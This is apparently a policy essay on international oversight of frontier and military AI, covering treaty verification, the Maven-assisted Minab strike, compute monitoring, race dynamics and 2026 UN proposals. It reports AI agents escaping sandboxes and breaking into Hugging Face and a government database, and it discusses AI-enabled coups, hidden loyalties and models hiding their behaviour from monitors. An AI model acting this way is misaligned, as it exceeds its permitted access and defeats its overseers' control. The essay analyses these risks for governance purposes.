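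The EU AI Act's military exemption covers only systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a company that sells one model to both hospitals and an army has to meet the Act's requirements for that model. But the company could build a separate version for the army without the safeguards, and the Act would not cover it. Governments insist on such exemptions because they don't want outsiders examining their weapons, and many would refuse to sign an agreement that lacked one.

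### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans having an entire class of weapon, with no exemption for militaries. But its members have no reliable way to check whether the others are obeying it.

The ban's wording is part of the difficulty, because it lets states keep dangerous microbes for protective or peaceful purposes, though only in types and quantities that those purposes can justify. A tank of bacteria for a vaccine can look much like one for a weapon, so an inspector would often have to judge what the owner intended.

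The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the convention but expanded its weapons programme after joining. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as a civilian drug business. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and other governments had no right to inspect the site. They could have complained to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Defectors eventually exposed the programme, as Wasil and colleagues note, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it in 1992.

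Negotiators then spent more than six years on a protocol that would have added inspections. Under the draft, states would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, accepted visits from a new international organisation, and faced an investigation if another member accused them of cheating. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed. American officials worried that inspections would expose commercial secrets, and argued that they would not catch a state determined to cheat.

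The argument has some force, because a small laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria from a tiny sample and clean up before inspectors arrive. It is weaker for a programme as large as the Soviet one. Biopreparat needed many sites and a large workforce, and even occasional visits would have made them harder to hide.

Twenty-five years later, members are still discussing verification. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a working group that is due to make recommendations in seven areas, including verification, to a review conference in 2027. In August 2026, with five days of negotiation left, delegates made progress on how a proposed science and technology mechanism would report to members but remained divided over controls on transfers of biological materials and expertise. When the group met again in December, UN Secretary-General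 António Guterres warned that the convention still provided no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, calls proposals for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons "disconnected from reality". The history of the Biological Weapons Convention supports this criticism for agreements that bind states. A government that wanted AI to help it design a pathogen could build its own model, or strip the safeguards from an open-weight one, and use it in a laboratory that no treaty allows anyone to inspect. The criticism applies much less to rules for companies, because assessors can test a hosted model's filters without access to a weapons laboratory.

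### Maven and the Minab school strike

The Maven Smart System, supplied by the American company Palantir, is software that combines military intelligence and helps commanders choose targets. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that Maven helped the United States and Israel strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The total reached 13,000 within a month.

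A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but planners had probably chosen many of them in advance, so the average doesn't measure how long anyone spent on each. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Newsweek that operators have very little time to review such systems' output, and that mistakes are therefore inevitable.

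On the first day, at least one American missile hit a girls' school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, and nobody has produced a final count.

The errors behind the strike seem to have begun years earlier. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays American reports of what Pentagon investigators found. The US military had once identified the site as a military facility, but satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying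 data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence. The Pentagon had also reduced the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026).

How much AI contributed to the Minab strike is still in dispute. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, while David Petraeus, a retired US general, said he believed a human had made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Both could be true, since a person can approve a target that software has proposed. But that approval is little safeguard if the person assumes the software has already checked the data.

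Experts commissioned by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. If they are right, the missile hit its intended target, and the error was in choosing that target. Their conclusion does not show whether the software or the people using it introduced the error.

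The law of armed conflict applied to the strike, but no treaty written for AI did. That law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, whether or not they use software. The UN experts found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. Their report is not binding, and the White House and State Department rejected it.

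In July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon publish its own findings on the Minab school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had not done so by 26 November. After a civil air crash, by contrast, ICAO's standards require the investigating country to publish a final report, so that other airlines can avoid the same mistake. Other armies that use targeting software have had to learn about Minab mostly from leaks.

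The strike was far from a global catastrophe, but a similar mistake could help cause one. Officers handling a nuclear warning could also trust old data because they assumed a computer, or somebody in another office, had checked it.

### Inspections that do reach states

IAEA inspectors already visit some of the most sensitive sites in the world to check that countries without nuclear weapons are not using their nuclear material to make them. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and the agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one. Inspectors can weigh the material, seal the containers and leave cameras running, then return to check whether anything is missing.

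The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has 193 member states. Its inspectors routinely visit chemical plants, and one member can ask them to investigate another at short notice. They oversaw the destruction of more than 70,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, a task completed in 2023. The Chemical Weapons Convention also bans members from trading certain chemicals with countries that have not joined. Trager and colleagues propose a similar rule for AI.

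The United States and Russia have even inspected each other's nuclear forces. Wasil and colleagues describe how the first START treaty let each country station inspectors around the clock at certain sites, where they checked every vehicle large enough to carry an item the treaty limited.

All these arrangements gave inspectors something physical to count and a legal right to enter. Under nuclear safeguards, the IAEA cannot impose penalties itself, but it can report a country to the UN Security Council, which can. After an Iranian opposition group revealed secret nuclear work in 2002, IAEA inspectors confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. UN sanctions followed, and in 2015 Iran agreed to limit its programme and accept extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief.

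But good inspections were not enough to save that deal. The United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions. Iran kept to the deal at first, according to IAEA reports, and then gradually stopped complying.

Inspectors can also miss what a government doesn't declare. They visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites throughout the 1980s without discovering that it was working on a bomb. Syria used chemical weapons while a member of the OPCW, which responded by suspending some of its rights. The strongest states have kept the most control over what outsiders see. The five countries recognised as nuclear powers by the Non-Proliferation Treaty can keep their weapons programmes closed to the IAEA. Russia halted inspections under the last START treaty in 2022, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

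Inspection has therefore worked in two situations: when powerful states wanted to restrain weaker ones, and when two rivals each wanted to see the other's arsenal badly enough to reveal their own. Inspecting military AI would require a bargain of the second kind, at least between the United States and China.

### Counting chips instead of plutonium

AI chips are the most promising thing for inspectors to count. Trager and colleagues think computing power may be easier to control internationally than algorithms or data, the other two main ingredients of AI, because chips are physical objects. They suggest a register of owners in which each specialised chip would have its own identity number. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so these could be registered at the factory.

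How well this would work depends on the size of the model. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and uses 1.4 kilowatts of electricity, including cooling. Training a very large model might take 10^27 operations. With 100,000 chips, that would take 10^27 ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about nine and a half months. The data centre would use 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. Foreign intelligence agencies would have a good chance of finding it.

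A model at the threshold of 10^24 operations that Trager and colleagues suggest for licences would need only a thousandth of that computation. One thousand chips could train it in a month, using 1.4 megawatts, in a building that would not attract attention. The countries involved would also own millions of chips, so an army could keep a thousand of them off the records.

Counting the chips in a data centre, even a very large one, would not reveal what they were doing, because the same chips can forecast the weather, run a chatbot or train a model to attack computer networks, whereas plutonium has few uses. Researchers have proposed chips that keep a tamper-resistant record of their work, which inspectors could compare with the owner's account. A government that accepted this method for military AI would have to let foreigners check records from its classified data centres. It would also have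 to trust that the chips contained no hidden means of spying, which would be difficult if a rival had designed them.

Inspectors would be much less able to control how an army uses a model after training. A trained model is a file that an army can copy and run on a small number of chips. Inspectors could not have learned from a worldwide chip register how Central Command was using Maven. A ban on AI in nuclear command would be even harder to verify, because a government could delete the software before an inspection and reinstall it the next day.

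Inspectors could therefore monitor data centres to help limit the training of the largest models, somewhat as they monitor uranium plants under nuclear safeguards. Monitoring data centres would do almost nothing to control autonomous weapons or AI-assisted targeting.

### Whether civilian standards would spread to armies

Trager and colleagues think civilian rules could influence armed forces through the suppliers they share with civilian industry. They argue that, at the very least, civilian safety rules could "become a de facto standard to which military AI will be held".

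Aviation offers some support for this. The FAA certified the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker, a modified Boeing 767, even though the Chicago Convention does not cover military aircraft. But the FAA assesses whether an aircraft is safe to fly, and has no standards for how the military selects targets.

Armed forces also buy commercial AI. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the US government has said in a lawsuit that it used Grok, a model from Elon Musk's AI company, to support strikes on Iran. A civilian standard that made Grok more accurate or harder to hack would also have benefited the armed forces.

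It is less clear whether the IAIO's rules would cover such a model. Trager and colleagues define civilian AI by who builds it, which would include Grok because a private company developed it for the public. Elsewhere they say the distinction depends on how people use the technology, which would put Grok outside the rules once it helped plan strikes. The IAIO could avoid the problem by regulating how companies train and test every commercial model, whoever buys it later, while leaving its military use to governments.

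Even then, armies might demand versions without the safeguards that matter most for preventing a catastrophe. A filter that stops criminals from using a model to attack power stations would also stop a military hacking unit, so the unit would want it removed. Nuclear command has no close civilian equivalent, so civilian developers would have little reason to test how a model behaves when it has ten minutes to interpret a missile warning.

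Data quality should be an easier case, because banks and hospitals also need to know when their information is out of date. A standard could require software to show the age of the evidence behind each recommendation, and to withhold the recommendation until someone had confirmed any evidence older than a set limit. This rule might have prevented the Minab strike, if the person confirming the evidence had checked a recent satellite image.

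But the Pentagon would have had to ask for it. Larry Lewis, who founded a centre on autonomy and AI at the Center for Naval Analyses, a US research organisation, told Newsweek that militaries rarely request features that prevent civilian harm, so their suppliers don't provide them. A standards body cannot change what a defence ministry orders, but it could still write the rule on outdated evidence, and a legislature unhappy about Minab could refuse to fund targeting software that did not meet it.

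## The race between developers and the concentration of power

AI could cause a catastrophe even if everyone followed the existing rules. Competing developers could push one another into releasing systems that nobody understood well enough to control. Or the systems could work as their owners intended, and the owners could use them to rule everyone else. Inspectors would find no violation in either case unless a standards body had first decided what to prohibit.

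### Why caution can cost a company its position

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argued that competition could lead AI companies to spend too little on safety. Testing takes time and money, and a careful company sometimes has to delay or abandon a product. In most industries, companies recover some of this cost because customers pay more for safer products, and courts punish companies that sell dangerous ones. These incentives are weaker in AI because customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, and many of the people it might harm never chose to use it.

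Delay hurts a developer more if being first is valuable, for example because the leader gets scarce chips and researchers before anyone else. Askell and colleagues accept that being first may not be valuable, since followers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They therefore present their argument as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios. In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was only 93 days behind the leading public models, which suggests that a lead is hard to keep. It also means that a leader who stopped for three months could lose its lead.

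A race can be dangerous even when one side is far ahead. Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe modelled competition between states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) and found that a state well behind its rival may gamble on skipping safety work because it has little chance of winning otherwise. A standards body that signed up only the leaders would leave out the developers with this motive.

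### How inspection changes the best choice

Suppose two equally strong developers each choose between testing carefully and cutting corners. The invented scores below show how well one of them does, counting both its profits and its own risk of disaster. If there is a standard, a developer caught breaking it loses 2 points.

| One developer's choice | Score if its rival is careful | Score if its rival cuts corners |
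|---|---|---|
| Test carefully | 3 | 0 |
| Cut corners with no standard | 4 | 1 |
| Cut corners when inspectors catch 10% of breaches | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| Cut corners when inspectors catch 90% of breaches | 2.2 | −0.8 |

Without a standard, a developer scores higher by cutting corners, whatever its rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both cut corners and get 1 point each, instead of the 3 they would each get if neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to AI companies.

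A standard does not change a developer's best choice if inspectors rarely check compliance. Cutting corners gains a developer 1 point, so a 2-point penalty deters it only if inspectors catch more than half of all breaches. If they catch one in ten, the average penalty is only 0.2 points, and cutting corners is still the better choice. If they catch nine in ten, the average penalty is 1.8 points, and careful testing is the better choice whatever the rival does. If a developer believed that winning the race was worth 100 points, the same penalty would not deter it even if inspectors caught every breach.

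The developers may not be in a prisoner's dilemma. Askell and colleagues believe that many companies would like to take less risk than competition pushes them to take. Suppose a developer fears a disaster so much that cutting corners while its rival tests carefully scores only 2. It would then prefer to test carefully as long as its rival does too. If *q* is the chance that the rival tests carefully, testing carefully scores 3*q* on average and cutting corners scores 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so testing carefully is better when *q* is above one-half. An inspector could provide good evidence that the rival is testing carefully, and the developer would then do the same without the threat of a penalty.

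Lawfare, a website on national security law, quotes a market-leading AI company as saying it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner". Nobody can yet verify such a pause, so the company risks little by saying this. A working inspection system would let others check whether the company follows through.

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make developers more likely to cooperate: high trust in each other (a high *q* in this example), a large gain from joint caution (the 3), a small loss if a rival cheats (the 0), a small gain from cheating (the 4), and a bad outcome for everyone if nobody is careful (the 1). A standards body could improve several of these at once. For example, if inspectors spotted a rival's secret training run within a week, a company that had paused could restart having lost only a week.

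### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that frontier developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and that a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

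OpenAI suggests using perplexity as a common measure of progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a piece of text, and a lower score is better. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, while a better model that gives each a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and is hard to dispute, as long as every developer uses the same text and counts words the same way. Assessors would need to keep the text secret, because a model that had seen it during training would score too well.

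But a model can become much better at hacking or research without becoming better at predicting ordinary text, especially in the later stages of training, when developers reward it for completing tasks. So a developer could stay within a perplexity limit while its model became much more dangerous. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the post, notes that OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests. The committee would still have to choose those tests, and no test of monitoring can rule out that a model is hiding its behaviour.

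Constantin points out that the post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. OpenAI has therefore proposed a common rule without inspection or a penalty. Such a rule would change nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, but if the companies would all prefer to be careful together, adding inspection might be enough.

OpenAI says it has already slowed down on its own. It paused one kind of training for two weeks in the summer, after the Hugging Face break-in. In September, an agent again escaped from a sandbox, and OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the company's security upgrades after the break-in had proved insufficient.

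These pauses are evidence that a leading company will delay its work for safety without an agreement. They are weaker evidence that it would accept a long delay, or pause when only other people were at risk. OpenAI was repairing a failure in its own laboratory, which it had reason to do anyway, and it released a new leading model in November.

On the day OpenAI made its proposal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company would also postpone the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Landymore (2026) adds in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build later ones. Six weeks is nearly half of the leaders' 93-day advantage, so Anthropic could not repeat such delays often without losing ground.

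Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants outside evaluators to work inside each frontier company, with access similar to an employee's, so that promises like these can be verified. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. An evaluator who sat with the training team would be much more likely to notice a hidden training run than one who visited once a year. Anthropic has started working with such evaluators, but their reports do not help it verify the promises of a competitor that has none.

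*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also argues that competition can improve safety. When a researcher joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This "race to the top" probably works best for practices that help a company recruit or sell, and is less likely to persuade a company to give up months of progress. Amodei acknowledges that the approach works better for the leading company, and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field.

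An agreement among American companies would also leave out China. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. He therefore thinks an international agreement is probably necessary, and he would pause AI research to pursue one. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build the technology first. They disagree mostly about how long safety research would take. American rules could provide a few extra months for it, but only an agreement that China also trusts could provide a decade.

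### When cooperation becomes a cartel

Companies that agree to slow down together may break competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes four ways to organise a pause after a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities:

- Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure.
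- The developers agree in advance to pause under certain conditions.
- They hire a single auditor and all pause if any of their models fails.
- The law requires them to run the tests and pause.

A prior agreement between companies carries the greatest legal risk. A legal requirement would largely avoid this risk because the companies would be obeying the state rather than an agreement with each other. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination would need government support.

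Uncertainty about competition law may already be discouraging more modest cooperation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that American companies are not working together to stop Chinese developers from copying their models' abilities. A legislature could exempt safety agreements from competition law, but a few dominant companies with permission to coordinate could keep out newcomers and raise prices. The exemption would therefore have to be narrow, perhaps letting companies share test results but not release dates. But a coordinated slowdown would require companies to agree on release dates, so a government that wanted a slowdown would do better to set the pace itself.

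### How a few people could escape accountability

Slowing the race by having fewer competitors would increase the risk of concentrated power. OpenAI's post says that competition gives people choice and "helps prevent a concentration of power".

Leaders have always needed other people's help. During the 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, some units refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. In 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within a week. The soldiers and employees had influence because nobody else could do their work, even though they had no legal right to decide who was in charge.

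AI could remove that influence. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways a small group might use AI to seize power. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only one person. Somebody could secretly train widely used systems to be loyal to a particular company or politician. Or a few people could keep the most capable models to themselves, and have the equivalent of thousands of expert hackers and strategists while their opponents had none.

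A company would probably find it harder than a government to take over a country, because governments have armies and can arrest executives. But a company might not need to take over if ministries, banks and the armed forces all depended on its models, because officials might then hesitate to enforce the law against it. A state that led the world in AI could gain similar influence over countries that relied on its companies.

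Sam Altman has repeatedly warned about concentrated control of AI. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in* (2026) reported his concern that a handful of companies or people would control AI and leave everyone else without a say. But The Decoder observed that his statement of OpenAI's principles proposed giving everyone access to AI and did not mention a variety of competing suppliers. That omission matters because a company can withdraw access. Freely downloadable models avoid that problem, but criminals can download them too.

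### Losing influence gradually

People could also lose control without anybody seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they depend on people's participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did most of this work better and more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to serve people's interests.

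Each step could look sensible. A company replaces its staff with AI because its competitors have done so. Wages fall, so the government comes to rely on taxing AI companies, and ministers listen to those companies more closely. This would be a large change in the United States, where personal income and payroll taxes provide about four-fifths of federal revenue. AI systems might also write most of the news and advise voters and ministers, which could make it hard for people to notice that they had lost influence or organise to regain it. Kulveit and colleagues think a permanent loss of influence could become an existential catastrophe, even if no AI system ever disobeyed its owner.

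Elections, courts and property rights would not disappear just because people stopped working. Voters could tax AI profits and share the money, and people with good AI advisers might defend their interests better than they do now. The evidence from countries that depend on oil revenue is mixed. Many of their governments need little tax from their citizens and give them little say, but Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, has remained one. Strong institutions can therefore survive when a government depends less on its citizens' labour, though Norway's government still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals, police and army.

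### What a standard could require

A standards body could write rules against some of these dangers, but each rule would require a decision that technical experts have no authority to make.

| Possible requirement | What an assessor could check | What courts or legislatures would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Developers search their models for hidden loyalties | Training records and test results | Whom a government's model should obey when a president and a court disagree |
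| Executives need a second person's approval to use the strongest internal models for sensitive work | Access rights and usage logs | Who outside the company may see the logs and act on them |
| Developers offer their best models to outsiders within a fixed time | Dates of internal use and release | Whether a government may force a company to supply its rivals |
| Humans make certain decisions themselves | Whether a named person had the time and information to decide | Which decisions these should be |

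Even the rule on hidden loyalties, which seems the most technical, would raise a constitutional question. Nobody would openly defend a model that secretly worked for its developer, and assessors could at least check who was able to alter the training data. But suppose a president ordered an AI-run police force to arrest election officials and a court forbade it. A standard requiring the model to "obey the law" would not settle which order to follow, so engineers would have to build an answer into the model. An international committee could hardly decide the question for them, since its members would include one-party states that reject any court's right to overrule the party.

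The rule on sharing models is a matter for competition law, and it conflicts with safety because a release deadline would prevent a developer from holding back a model to fix a dangerous fault. Competition authorities already have powers to open up markets, but they work slowly. In 2020 the US government sued Google over its dominance of internet search, and a judge did not order remedies until 2025. At the pace of AI development in 2026, the market could change completely during a case that long.

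Gradual disempowerment is even harder to write into a standard because no single company causes it. An assessor could measure the share of a tax office's decisions that people make, but could not say what the right share was. A standards body could help by publishing these measurements in a common form and leaving voters to decide whether to act on them.

Any body powerful enough to prevent these outcomes would also need limits on its own power. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Altman has proposed an American-led forum that would certify countries and companies and enforce its rules by controlling access to frontier models and markets. Supporters could see this as a way to penalize violations, which other plans lack, but a government outside the forum might see it as the concentration of power it feared.

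### Whether standards protect the companies that write them

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to supervise. Critics see this danger in the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning on the model of FINRA. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Stan. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against the plan (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Both men run competitors of the three companies and have commercial reasons to object, though they may still be right.

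Large companies can benefit even from well-meant rules because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. As an illustration, if the required tests cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of its revenue on them, while one with $100 million would spend 20 per cent. Axios notes that the three companies already have the lawyers and security teams that strict rules would require.

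The companies reply that the rules would apply only to the few models powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, which most start-ups don't build. Hassabis, who proposed the FINRA model, has said that industry should provide most of the money because the body would need world-class staff and a lot of computing power. Amodei has said that critics have sometimes accused Anthropic of regulatory capture because it supports regulation. He could reply that he and his competitors have asked for laws that would bind them too, and that they lost time through their summer and autumn delays.

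The reply is convincing only if the threshold is kept at the right level. If the body defined a frontier model by a fixed amount of computation, smaller companies would cross the threshold every year as computing power got cheaper, with models that were no longer remarkable. The three founders would be under little pressure to raise the threshold. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would be fairer, and the body could charge fees in proportion to revenue so that small developers could afford the tests.

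Financial regulation shows the risk of relying on insiders. Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, had served on the board of governors of FINRA's predecessor. But the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, also failed to uncover his fraud despite repeated tips, so public oversight can fail too. Steele concludes in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* (2026) that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public supervision. Gadinis worries more about politicians in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), and prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House controls.

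FINRA has protections that the companies' plan would have to replace. The Securities and Exchange Commission must approve most of FINRA's rules, and a broker can appeal to the commission against a penalty. If the AI body refused to certify a small developer, that developer would have to appeal to an organisation its largest competitors had created. Its main alternative would be to sue those competitors under competition law.

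## What governments and companies have agreed to put under common standards

Governments could supply the public oversight that the three companies' plan lacks. In autumn 2026, groups of governments signed two statements on frontier AI, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in September and the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security in November. Neither is a treaty, and the United States and China have not signed either one. But officials argue over how such statements are worded, so the wording is reasonable evidence of what the signatories would let a standards body do.

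### The Call for Control

Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The signatories mention AI systems that bypassed test safeguards and entered real computer systems without permission. They also note warnings from scientists and executives that AI could develop faster than people can manage its risks. They don't mention biological weapons or criminals, although their phrase "serious risks to safety and security" could cover both.

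The signatories want companies to test models before release and give outside evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to expertise. They also want UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

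The last request describes something like the IAIO, but the signatories promise only to explore such an institution, not to found one. They don't say what the thresholds should be, who would inspect whom, or what would happen to a country that failed an inspection. They call for "mandatory" testing, but none of them promises to pass a law requiring it.

The Finnish version lists leaders and ministers from 20 countries, plus the president of the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Dutch government's version had 21 countries a day later, and that the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India were missing. Germany signed, as did several countries outside Europe, including Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. But none of the signatory countries is home to a company that makes one of the leading models.

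### Proposals at the Security Council

Two days later, France used its presidency of the UN Security Council to hold a meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) calls it the Council's first meeting on the subject. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

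Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the UN Security Council about three threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting incidents. He also wants governments to license frontier AI, and he rejected the companies' argument that competition prevents them from slowing down. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he said, as quoted by Stanciuc (2026) in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. A company willing to slow down alone can do so, but one that first needs proof that its rivals are slowing down too cannot act without that proof.

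Sam Altman of OpenAI named two main dangers, loss of control and concentration of power. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called for common standards for testing abilities, assessing risks and keeping people in charge, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. OpenAI had published its ideas for measuring automated research the day before. He also said that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent. Taken literally, this would rule out every frontier model, because nobody can prove that a risk is zero. An assessor could more easily apply his other demand, that companies should not train a model without a strong case that people will be able to control it.

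Dario Amodei of Anthropic emphasised misuse and loss of control. He suggested that countries start with narrow agreements they could all support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. They would also build systems to evaluate frontier models and verify one another's commitments, and agree on common tests and a way to report serious incidents to each other.

The ban should be easy to agree on, because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its members to develop these weapons by any method, and all five permanent members of the Security Council belong to it. But the ban alone would add little, since a state that secretly breaks the convention would break the ban too. It would be more useful if it led countries to impose duties on companies, such as regular outside tests of the biology filters on hosted models.

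Xinhua reports that Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, called the "asymmetry of powerful AI" the biggest risk. He meant that attackers may have better AI than defenders, and that a few companies and countries may have much better AI than the rest. He suggested making companies share full records of what their agents did in an incident, and called for more use of open-source AI. Hugging Face hosts open-weight models, so it would benefit, but it was also the victim of the July break-in and knows what information it lacked. More use of open-source AI conflicts with the other speakers' proposals in one respect, because a later standard cannot be applied to models that people have already downloaded.

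The speakers agreed most clearly on the risk of losing control of AI and on the need to report incidents. Altman and Amodei also both said that AI's power should not end up with one company or country (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*). Neither man's reported proposals for standards included a way to prevent that concentration of power.

### Where the major powers stand

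Britain was the most enthusiastic of the larger powers. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband said the companies were right to warn that governments could not leave safety to them. Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Miliband wants to use the position to seek a single set of global standards. France also called for common rules.

The United States refused. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that worries about control did not justify constraining AI with a "new global governance structure". A day earlier, President Trump had told the General Assembly that his government was completely opposed to any "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology, as quoted in Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

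China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cooperation across borders (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*). Nine days earlier, Chinese authorities had released a new version of their AI safety framework (Zhang, 2026, *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*). In 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai, so its support for cooperation does not necessarily mean that it would join a body that Western governments designed.

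According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Russia's deputy ambassador said each state should decide on its own controls, and any dialogue should be between governments and be based on consensus. That would leave little room for an independent inspectorate.

The United States and Russia can each veto a Security Council resolution, so the Council is very unlikely to create a standards body. The G20 works by consensus, but it includes the United States, China, Russia, India and the EU, and it could issue a statement without setting up a new institution.

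The United States objects more to global governance than to testing. It has a voluntary scheme in which developers let the government review frontier models before release, while China, the United Arab Emirates and the EU have their own systems of checks, according to *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report*, a Free Press Journal article about a think tank's study from July. Kratsios wants governments to build national expertise and share best practice. American experts could help ISO write a common test method without contradicting him, because ISO has no power to punish anyone. The IAIO would be much harder to reconcile with his position, because it would audit the American regulator and could cut the country off from foreign markets.

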